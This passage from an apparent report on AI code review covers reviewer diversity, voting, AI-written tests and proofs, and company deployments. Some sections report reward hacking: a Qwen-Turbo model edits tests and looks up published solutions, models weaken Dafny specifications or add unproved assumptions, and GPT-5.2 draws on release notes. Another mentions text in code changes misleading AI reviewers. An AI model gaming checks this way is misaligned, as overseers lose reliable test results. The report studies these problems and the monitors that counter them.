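Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs and Claude fixed 26 of them, which suggests that sharing a model is not the main obstacle. Some of Codex's fixes may have come from a second try at the problem rather than from noticing a mistake. Ten of Claude's programs failed, and each reviewer fixed three of them. On this evidence, a reviewer's strength matters more than whether it differs from the author, although ten failures are too few to settle the question.

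Codex broke 13 programs, but it might do less damage in an ordinary review, where many of those rewrites would have been comments that the author could have rejected. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the program needs any change.

Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help*. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

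That could mean that a different model finds different errors, or just that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.31. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

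The result for code alone is less encouraging. A single review by Claude scored higher on the Python code than one by any other model, though Song didn't test whether the difference was significant. The other models did better on the tutorials. They also raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a tool or feature didn't exist.

The study needs replication because it is a single-author preprint, a program rather than a person matched the comments to the planted errors, and no original output from Claude's reviews survives. Still, its results match the larger studies' finding that a model from another company has partly different blind spots, but far from independent ones.

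### A fresh context or different instructions

An easier option is to keep the same model but start a new session, so that the reviewer sees the change without the conversation that produced it, which might lead the model to repeat the author's reasoning. This made little difference in Song's data. Claude's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, and the gap wasn't statistically significant. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the conversation.

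A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, lower than a review in a fresh session. A fresh session therefore seems a sensible default, since it takes little extra effort. But there is no good evidence that it removes a model's blind spots, which come from training that is the same in every session.

Changing the style of the instructions seems to do even less. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different prompts shared about as many failures as programs written under the same prompt. Hossain and colleagues likewise found no difference in error correlation between judges prompted in the same style and judges prompted in different styles.

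Instructions that contain new information are more promising. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) studied AI judges of programs in COBOL, an old language that many business systems still use. Experts examined the judges' output on 100 programs with known faults and found recurring omissions, especially where a fault depended on lines far apart in the program. The researchers then added hints from a separate analysis of the code to the judges' prompts, to point them to what they had overlooked.

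In Anthropic's test on known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many once it had the relevant rule. In the online shop example, one line saying that the £50 minimum applies before vouchers would probably reveal the voucher mistake, while telling three reviewers to be "careful", "sceptical" and "creative" probably wouldn't. Checks that run the program can also supply facts that someone reading the code would have to guess. But hints and rules only help with blind spots that somebody already knows about.

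### Voting among several reviewers

A company can also run several reviewers and combine their verdicts. Monperrus proposes approving a change only when all the reviewing agents agree. How well this works depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are and on the voting rule.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If any one of them can block a change, a defect gets through only when all three miss it. This happens 0.8% of the time if they are independent, and 4.8% of the time if they behave identically on 21% of defects and independently on the rest. Under a majority vote, a defect gets through whenever at least two miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time with independent reviewers and 12.4% with the correlated ones. Requiring all three to approve catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound changes and these errors are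 independent, together they block about 14% of them.

Voting, in which several versions of a program run on the same input and the majority's answer counts, has reduced failures in experiments. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three from their 48 programs and found that the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. They reasonably take this as evidence that such groups are worth using.

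Much of the gain, however, came from outvoting unusually bad programs. One program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures in the study. Voting removed that extreme, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs had the same fault. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups.

Nogueira and colleagues compared the gain from voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the possible gain, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Going from three programs to five hardly changed either figure, so a company is likely to gain more from choosing a different model than from running the same one again.

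A more varied panel of models isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, with an effective number of only 1.4. The small judges were more independent partly because they made so many errors.

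More elaborate voting rules haven't solved the problem either. Hossain and colleagues built rules that give less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors, and screened them on 11 sets of factual and coding tasks. None of the 11 met their conditions for showing a benefit over a plain majority vote. Text inside a code change can also mislead an AI reviewer, and the same text may mislead several reviewers.

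A company can estimate the correlation on its own code by running two reviewers on old changes with known defects and counting how many defects each one misses and how many both miss. If each misses 30 of 100 defects, independent reviewers would both miss about 9. If both miss 18, the correlation is 0.43 ((0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21), and the second reviewer catches only 40% of the defects the first one missed, although it catches 70% of all defects. As with OpenAI's test, the known defects have to come from a source other than the two reviewers, or the count will leave out defects that both miss.

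## Tests and formal proofs written by AI

An AI reviewer's verdict is the opinion of a model that can have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. Tests and formal proofs give verdicts that don't rely on a model's opinion. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A formal proof is a computer-checkable argument that the code meets its specification (the statement of what it should do) for every possible input.

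Language models can write tests and formal proofs, which could let a company check much more code without adding reviewers. But a person or a model still has to decide what the right result is.

### One discount rule, tested and proved

Suppose the online shop wants to give 10% off orders over £100. A coding agent reads this as £100 or more, writes the code that way and adds three tests.

| Order | Discount the shop wants | Discount the test expects | Discount the code gives |
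|---|---|---|---|
| £99.99 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £100.00 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| £150.00 | £15 | £15 | £15 |

All three tests pass. The agent followed good practice by testing the boundary, but it recorded its own misreading as the right answer. A common safeguard, which the Qwen Team use in *The Verification Horizon*, is to require that new tests fail on the old code and pass on the new. That doesn't catch the mistake here, because the old code gave no discount and so failed the £100 test as required.

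The agent could also prove the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With amounts in pence, the program might look like this:

```
method Discount(total: int) returns (discount: int)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 10000 ==> discount == total / 10
  ensures total < 10000 ==> discount == 0
{
  if total >= 10000 {
    discount := total / 10;
  } else {
    discount := 0;
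  }
}
```

The lines that start with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification, and the part in braces is the code. Dafny checks the code against the specification without running it. If the total is 10,000 or more, the code takes the first branch and sets the discount to a tenth of the total, which satisfies the first "ensures" line. If the total is lower, the code sets the discount to zero, which satisfies the second. Every total falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers all of them.

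The proof is valid, but the code still wrongly takes £10 off an order of exactly £100. If a person corrected the specification so that the discount applied only above 10,000 pence, Dafny would reject the code.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

Loops are harder to prove because a program may go round them any number of times. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and should return n(n + 1)/2. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that after i passes the running total equals i(i + 1)/2. At the start both are zero. If the invariant holds after i passes, the next pass adds i + 1:

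i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so the invariant still holds when the loop ends at i = n.

A model can guess invariants freely, because the verifier rejects any that don't work. In Lean, another language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so people have to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. Dafny relies on a larger automatic solver, so people have to trust more software.

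The model can still cheat by weakening the specification or by adding an instruction that makes the verifier assume something without proof. Breen and colleagues check that the original specification is still in the finished file and reject any file that contains such an instruction. They use a language model to look for subtler tricks, so their checks still depend partly on a model's judgment.

### What a person still has to check

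In the discount example, a person has to compare the specification with what the shop wants. She doesn't need to read the code, because Dafny has confirmed that it matches the specification. If the comparison takes 10 minutes and a full review took 30, a team with 10 hours a day for reviewing could approve 60 changes instead of 20.

For a rule this simple, the specification is about as long as the code, so she saves very little. She saves much more when the result is easier to describe than the method. A fast sorting program can be long, but its specification needs just two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. An agent can also rewrite the program repeatedly for speed, and nobody has to review it again unless the specification changes.

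A short specification can still omit a requirement. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. The person reviewing the specification has to look for missing requirements as well as incorrect ones.

Specifications for larger programs aren't always short either. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with an average of 63 specifications each. The strongest agent typically wrote 65 lines of code and over 1,000 lines of proof per project. Nobody would need to read the proof, but reading 63 specifications could easily take longer than reading 65 lines of code.

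Somebody who can't read Dafny could check examples instead. If the agent reported that an order of exactly £100 gets £10 off, the shop's manager would spot the mistake in seconds, but she couldn't correct cases she wasn't shown.

Misreadings like this seem to be common. The Qwen Team had a model label the replies that experienced engineers at the company gave to a coding assistant. Among the reasons for negative replies, faulty execution accounted for 56.6% and misunderstanding the request for 21.1%. A proof could in principle prevent much of the faulty execution, but not a misunderstanding that the model had also written into the specification.

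### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can be wrong even when people write them. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from SWE-bench. In each task, a model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it, which come from the developers' own pull requests. To build the set, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

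OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what a later audit found. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and picked out the 138 (27.6% of the set) that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. (A second passage in the post describes the 59.4% more loosely, as flaws in the tests, the task description or both.)

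In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task was for a tool to read type hints, and its tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description didn't specify. For example, one original pull request had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them.

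The 59.4% doesn't apply to tests in general, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks. If the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose were all sound, 16.4% of the full set would be flawed, which is still a lot for tasks that three experts had each approved.

The selection also hides tests that accept wrong code. Such a test makes a task easier, so o3 would probably have passed the task consistently and the auditors would never have looked at it. For a company that wants to merge changes without human review, these tests are more dangerous than tests that reject correct code, which mostly waste time and which a developer can repair if they can see them.

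Some models also passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that described the real fix. OpenAI recommended moving to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But according to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

Tests written by AI can be useful despite these problems. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, used them to check specifications that a model had written from plain-language requests. Their system splits a request into requirements and writes tests for each. When a test fails, the system repairs the part of the specification for that requirement. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 86.6% on the specification tasks in VERINA, a set of small Lean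 problems. Across different models, it beat other methods by up to 31.8 percentage points, though that gain comes from the whole system, not only the tests. However, a model that misreads "over £100" would probably put the same mistake in both the specification and the test.

### Models that train against tests

AI developers often train coding models by rewarding code that passes tests. The Qwen Team studied how a version of its Qwen-Turbo model exploited this. The team had already removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still sometimes edited the tests, wrote code to fit the tests it could see, or looked up the published solution. Looking up the solution worked best. The model did this in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

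The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of the model's actions and reduces the reward for suspicious shortcuts. An AI reviewer keeps looking for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
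| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

On test results alone, the model trained without the monitor looks better. It passed more tasks, but it solved far fewer of them legitimately.

The experiment is good evidence that tests can stop measuring what people want when a model trains against them, and that monitoring how the model works can reduce this problem. It probably overstates how well monitoring works, because the same kind of monitor both trained the model and counted its shortcuts. A shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect would count as honest work. Monitoring also brings back some reliance on judgement, because it uses a model to flag new behaviours that look suspicious.

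### How many programs AI can prove correct

Proofs offer less room for such tricks, so the main question has been whether models can write them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of specifications and asked for code with a proof. Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny, a system that feeds the verifier's error messages back to a model for up to 20 attempts. Two papers from October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, focus on the proofs.

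| Source | Task | Model or system | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Code and proof in Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| The same | Code and proof in Verus, a verifier for Rust | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| The same | Code and proof in Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | Missing proof steps in finished Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |
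| The same | Code and proof for 250 competition problems in Dafny | AxDafny | 56.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proof for 43 whole projects in Lean | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 projects (63%) |
| *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving*, October 2026 | Proof or disproof for VERINA's 189 tasks | EasyProver | 100% |
| *Solving VeriContest*, October 2026 | Proofs for every problem in VeriContest | Several agents | 100% |

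Bursuc and colleagues report higher headline figures (82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean) because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

The rows measure different tasks, so they don't form a single trend. But proving that small programs meet a given specification now looks close to solved. The VeriContest proofs took a median of three minutes and cost about a dollar each, which is very little compared with a human review, though one change may need many proofs. Much of the progress comes from verifier feedback. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 11.6% of the competition problems when it had a single attempt and no feedback.

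Whole projects were harder, at least in August. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications in Vero, but it finished only 27 projects because the remaining specifications depended on facts about the whole program that it failed to establish. On ten projects, no agent finished within the 90-minute limit. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models were less likely to complete a proof when it relied on more of the surrounding project. These results may soon be out of date, since EasyProver and the VeriContest agents came only two months after Vero.

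A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. Breen and colleagues took all 127 proved programs that AxDafny had produced for the easy and medium competition problems and ran them on the competition's original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 took too long or used too much memory, which the specifications didn't limit, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from translating the programs into Python, and the rest came from agents choosing simple, slow methods because those are easier to prove.

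### When AI writes the specification too

In nearly all of these tests, the model received a specification, but companies usually don't have one. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on the use of formal proofs. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that this limit matters more as models get better at code and proofs. Having a model write the specification as well brings back the problem in the discount example.

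In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write formal specifications. They gave each model a plain-language requirement and a C program that failed to meet it, without mentioning that the program was wrong. A specification that matched the requirement would expose the mistake. Each model wrote a matching specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. This estimate may be too low for GPT-5.5, which often wrote specifications too complex for the automatic classification. When the researchers read 50 of them, they judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method had counted 7. The models also ran without their extended reasoning mode.

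Most of the unfaithful specifications did no direct harm, because the verifier still failed to prove the wrong program. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 33 of the 903 wrong programs. GPT-5.5 had copied the program's mistake into 27 of those 33 specifications, and the other six were too weak to reveal the mistake. Among programs with branches but no loops, like the discount rule, the verifier accepted 9 of the 121 wrong programs, and GPT-5.5 had copied the mistake into all nine specifications.

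The verifier also rejected most correct programs, accepting only 126 of 500 with GPT-5.5's specifications. At these rates, if a company checked 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, about 4 defective changes and 227 sound ones would pass. Under 2% of the passing changes would be defective, compared with 7% after a clean review in the earlier illustration, but about 770 changes would still need some other check. The defective share would probably be higher in practice if one model wrote both the code and the specification, since people wrote the wrong programs in this study.

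Repeated revision can make a specification less faithful to the requirement. When GPT-5.5 revised its specifications after seeing the verifier's results, the number that matched the requirement rose after the first revision and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the revisions may make the specification fit the faulty code more closely. A company could avoid this by having a person approve the specification before the agent sees or writes any code, and then preventing the agent from changing the specification.

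Automatic checks can find some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification in Vero was impossible to meet, which revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. If the shop required 10% off every order over £100 but also limited discounts to £5, an agent could prove that no program satisfies both rules. It couldn't find the discount mistake this way, because a discount from £100 upwards is a consistent rule, even though it isn't the one the shop wanted.

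### Where proofs are worth the effort

Proofs suit software whose purpose people can state exactly and whose results don't depend much on the outside world. Vero's projects include data structures, programs that read and encode files, and smart contracts (programs that move digital money automatically). Mistakes in such code can be expensive. The rules it must follow seldom change, so a carefully checked specification stays useful for a long time.

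Ye and colleagues left out most software that runs many processes at once or depends on the order of events, because its specifications were too hard to translate into Lean. Software that relies on other companies' services is also awkward to write proofs about. A proof about the shop's checkout would have to assume how the payment company's system behaves, and it would no longer apply if that system changed.

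The appearance of a web page is hard to check with tests or proofs. The Qwen Team judged web pages against checklists, with about a third of the items covering looks, layout or ease of use. When an AI judge saw only the code and screenshots, models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. An AI judge that clicked through the working page avoided this problem, but the scores still depended on a model's judgment.

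Most existing software is also written in languages that weren't designed for formal proof. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files. A company could still start with the code where mistakes do the most damage. The online shop might move its price and discount rules into a small, formally proved component, have a person approve each change to the rules' specification, and keep ordinary tests and human review for the rest of the checkout.

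## What happened when organisations deployed AI review

Researchers have studied what happened to waiting times and reviewers' workloads at companies that deployed AI reviewers, though they know much less about how many defects reached users.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed account is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed company that sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues regard it as close to a best case.

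The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output barely changed at the announcement. It rose as individual developers adopted the tools, and reached the target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

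A target like this tempts developers to split one change into several pull requests. He and colleagues found no sign of that, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average, and the typical one was much longer.

### How the company kept up

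Within months of the announcement, much of the reviewing had moved to AI tools, which were reviewing more pull requests than people were.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

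These shares don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares applied to the 100, people commented on 39 of them, approved 50 without comment and didn't review 11. Of the 310 in April 2026, they commented on 65, approved about 146 without comment and didn't review 99.

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number they commented on rose by only about two thirds, not much faster than the number of reviewers. In the monthly records, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra changes got either a silent approval or no human review.

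A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, and the AI reviewer may already have raised the points they would have made. But reviewers who are short of time would also approve without comment.

Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval, so they didn't have to wait for a colleague. Waiting times then seemed to recover. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time from a developer's first saved work to the merge, the time that the slowest tenth of changes exceed. It climbed to about 66 hours during 2025 and fell in early 2026.

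But human review hadn't become faster. Among changes that a person commented on, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Instead, the share of merged changes that a person commented on had fallen from a peak of 48% to 21%.

The overall average time can fall while reviews slow down if fewer changes get human comments. Suppose half of all changes get human comments and take 60 hours on average, while the rest take 10. The overall average is 35 hours. If changes with comments later take 70 hours but only a fifth of changes get them, and the rest still take 10, the average drops to 22 hours.

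He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers. On this evidence, AI review can remove the wait for changes that people stop reviewing, but does little to shorten it for changes they still review.

Open-source projects also merge many pull requests without human review. In those covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without any human review, close to the 32% of pull requests that had none at the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by about half since early 2024. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, although longer changes with more routine code would also lower the figure.

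### Whether more defects got through

He et al. had no record of escaped defects, so they looked for indirect signs, such as the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change. That share fell slightly over the study.

The researchers also checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign that they spent a larger share of their effort on repairs.

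This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that human review wasn't preventing problems. If developers reverted 1% of human-reviewed changes and 1.5% of the others, raising the unreviewed share from 11% to 32% would raise the overall revert rate only from 1.06% to 1.16%. In this example, skipping human review makes a change 50% more likely to be reverted, but a modest improvement in the coding models could hide the whole effect. The company may also have let its safest changes skip review, in which case the unreviewed changes would be reverted less often than if they had been chosen at random.

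The total number of reverts probably still rose, as it may have at Anthropic, because the company was handling three times as many changes.

He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without the tools, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, which customers would welcome, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's records of reported bugs. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the difference may not be real.

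### What the company's results can't separate

He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output using the same difference-in-differences method as Chen and Stratton, but compared developers instead of firms. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and those who get a lot done also accumulate more AI use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

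The evidence on cause and effect is weaker still for AI review. The comparison between developers concerns AI coding tools, and its estimate already includes whatever help the AI reviewers gave. The figures on review coverage and waiting times are trends in a single company, with nothing to compare them to. We can't tell from them whether, without AI reviewers, the company's queue would have grown until developers slowed down, or people would have skipped just as many reviews and merged just as much code.

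The doubling was also measured in pull requests, which rose much faster than finished work in Chen and Stratton's data. He et al. had no data on released features, so they can't say whether pull requests also rose faster than finished work in their study.

### Developers who use AI review and still struggle

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company, presumably Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Most interviewees had especially heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. About 9% of those invited responded, and people with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to respond.

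AI review was nearly universal there. In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Yet 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

Newman and colleagues then tested whether people who used AI review more, or saw more of its comments, had less trouble keeping up. None of their four measures of use and exposure was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

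The tools may still help, because the people with the most to review have the most reason to use them. Suppose one developer gets 10 changes a week to review, a colleague gets 30, and each change takes half an hour. The first developer spends 5 hours a week on review and doesn't bother with AI. Her colleague faces 15 hours, so he starts using an AI reviewer that saves him 6 minutes per change, which cuts his total to 12 hours. He still has more trouble keeping up than she does. In a survey of people like these two, AI users would report more difficulty than non-users, even though the tool had reduced their difficulty.

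One interviewee at the company seems to have turned to AI because of his review load. He built his own review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. The survey also asked how review difficulty had changed over time, which helps account for people who had always been busy, but not for the possibility that the people whose queues grew the most were also the most likely to turn to AI.

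The survey also had almost no comparison group, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. Developers who never run the tool themselves still benefit when it gets authors to fix mistakes before human review, so the survey can't be used to compare teams that have AI review with teams that don't. If quicker reviews encourage a team to submit more changes, people can stay just as busy even though the tool saves time on every change.

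Among respondents who answered questions about their use of AI, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said they were faster and 11% said they were slower. These effects are self-reported, but they are consistent with the trouble people had keeping up, because a queue can still grow when each review gets quicker.

The survey is therefore evidence against the claim that adding AI review is enough to solve the problem, though the queue might still be even longer without it.

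### Why the reviews are hard to keep up with

Part of the problem is that changes have become harder to review. Among respondents who compared current reviews with those before AI-assisted coding, 60% said they saw oversized changes more often and 13% said less often. Nearly half (49%) said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Interviewees described authors who passed review comments straight to a coding agent and sent back whatever it produced, so the reviewer ended up supervising the agent.

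An AI reviewer can find mistakes in a change like that, but it can't make the author understand the change. This may be why developers favoured remedies that start before a colleague sees the code. When asked to choose the two most helpful strategies they had used or seen, apart from the AI tools themselves, 27% picked expecting authors to review their own changes first, and 26% picked giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. Having an AI tool screen changes before a person reads them was also popular. Newman and colleagues caution that they asked which strategies people found helpful and didn't test whether any worked.

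In the survey, 71% of respondents also said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, which is what supporters of AI review hope for. But 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than it used to, while 19% disagreed. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

### Shorter waits at Atlassian

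The most favourable results come from Atlassian, which makes the Jira planning tool and the Bitbucket code-hosting service. The company requires a colleague to review every change, and it added an AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, that comments on changes but leaves the decision to people. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the tool over a year in more than 1,900 repositories.

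The tool works in three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the change, its description, the linked Jira task and Atlassian's review guidelines, and writes comments. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, discards comments that don't match the code. Then a classifier discards comments unlikely to lead to a code change. Atlassian trained this classifier on more than 50,000 of the tool's earlier comments, each labelled by whether the developer then changed the code.

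Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of Rovo Dev's comments, not far below the 44.45% for comments by people. That rate is impressive for a model that was already old by 2026 and was given little of the code outside the change. The Jira task may have helped, because it often records what the change is supposed to do.

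The evaluation covers a large amount of real work, and a leading software engineering conference accepted the paper. The evaluation presumably covered only part of Atlassian's use of the tool, since the paper counts about 54,000 comments and *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of false claims in such comments, reports that Rovo Dev produces more than 40,000 a month. However, most of the paper's authors work at Atlassian, which sells the tool.

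The 38.7% figure should also be interpreted with some care, because the tool's last step selects comments by predicting the same outcome that the figure measures. That is a sensible way to avoid annoying developers. But if developers tend to put off dealing with rare or complicated faults, the classifier may learn to drop comments about those faults, even when the comments are accurate.

The fall in human comments is harder to interpret. If Rovo Dev had already pointed out a missing check, a human reviewer didn't have to write and discuss that comment, but she still had to read the code, and now the tool's comments too. Fewer comments could also mean that people were reading less carefully, as they may have been at the company that He and colleagues studied. The paper's main findings don't include how long people spent reviewing or how many defects reached customers, which Atlassian would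 need to know to tell these explanations apart.

Atlassian also says the team that built Rovo Dev cut its completion time by 45%, or more than a day. The tool's developers are probably its most motivated users, so other teams will probably gain less. Atlassian also reports that new engineers who used the tool merged their first change five days sooner than those who didn't, but engineers who readily try new tools may get started faster anyway.

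### Why the same kind of tool can lengthen the wait

The average time to close a pull request rose by about two and a half hours after the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* introduced an AI reviewer. That tool also only left comments. Developers made 88 sets of edits in response to them before any human reviewer had commented, which is what screening is supposed to achieve.

An AI reviewer saves the most time when it avoids a second round of human review. Suppose a colleague takes four hours to respond each time. If she sends a change back once, review takes at least eight hours. If the AI reviewer finds the same problem within 20 minutes and the author fixes it while waiting for her, she can approve the change after four hours. But if she would have approved the change the first time anyway, the AI reviewer can't speed it up, and the author may delay the merge to deal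 with its comments.

Suppose 20% of changes would have needed a second round of review and the AI reviewer saves four hours on every one of them, which is optimistic. The average saving across all changes is 0.8 hours. If its comments add one hour to each of the other 80%, they also add an average of 0.8 hours, which cancels the saving. At Google before AI reviewers, few changes needed a second round of comments. A team like that would have little time to save and many changes that the tool could delay, while a team whose changes often go back and forth has more to gain.

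Some of the contrast could also come from how each company measured time. Atlassian reports a median, while the other company reports an average, which a few very slow changes can raise a lot. The coding tools, workload and quality of the comments also differed. Newman and colleagues describe the wider research on how AI affects review speed and quality as mixed, which fits these two cases.

### How many suggestions developers used

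An AI reviewer's comments are worth the time they take only if developers can use them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by people and AI reviewers in 300 open-source GitHub projects. The study used 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Many comments included a suggestion, meaning replacement code that the developer could accept directly.

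Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the developer then changed the line to something closer to the suggested code and the change stayed in the merged version.

The AI reviewers made far more suggestions, however, so the totals are almost equal.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
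|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% (about 14,500) | 16.6% (about 14,600) |
| Not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |
| Not adopted for each one adopted | 0.8 | 5.0 |

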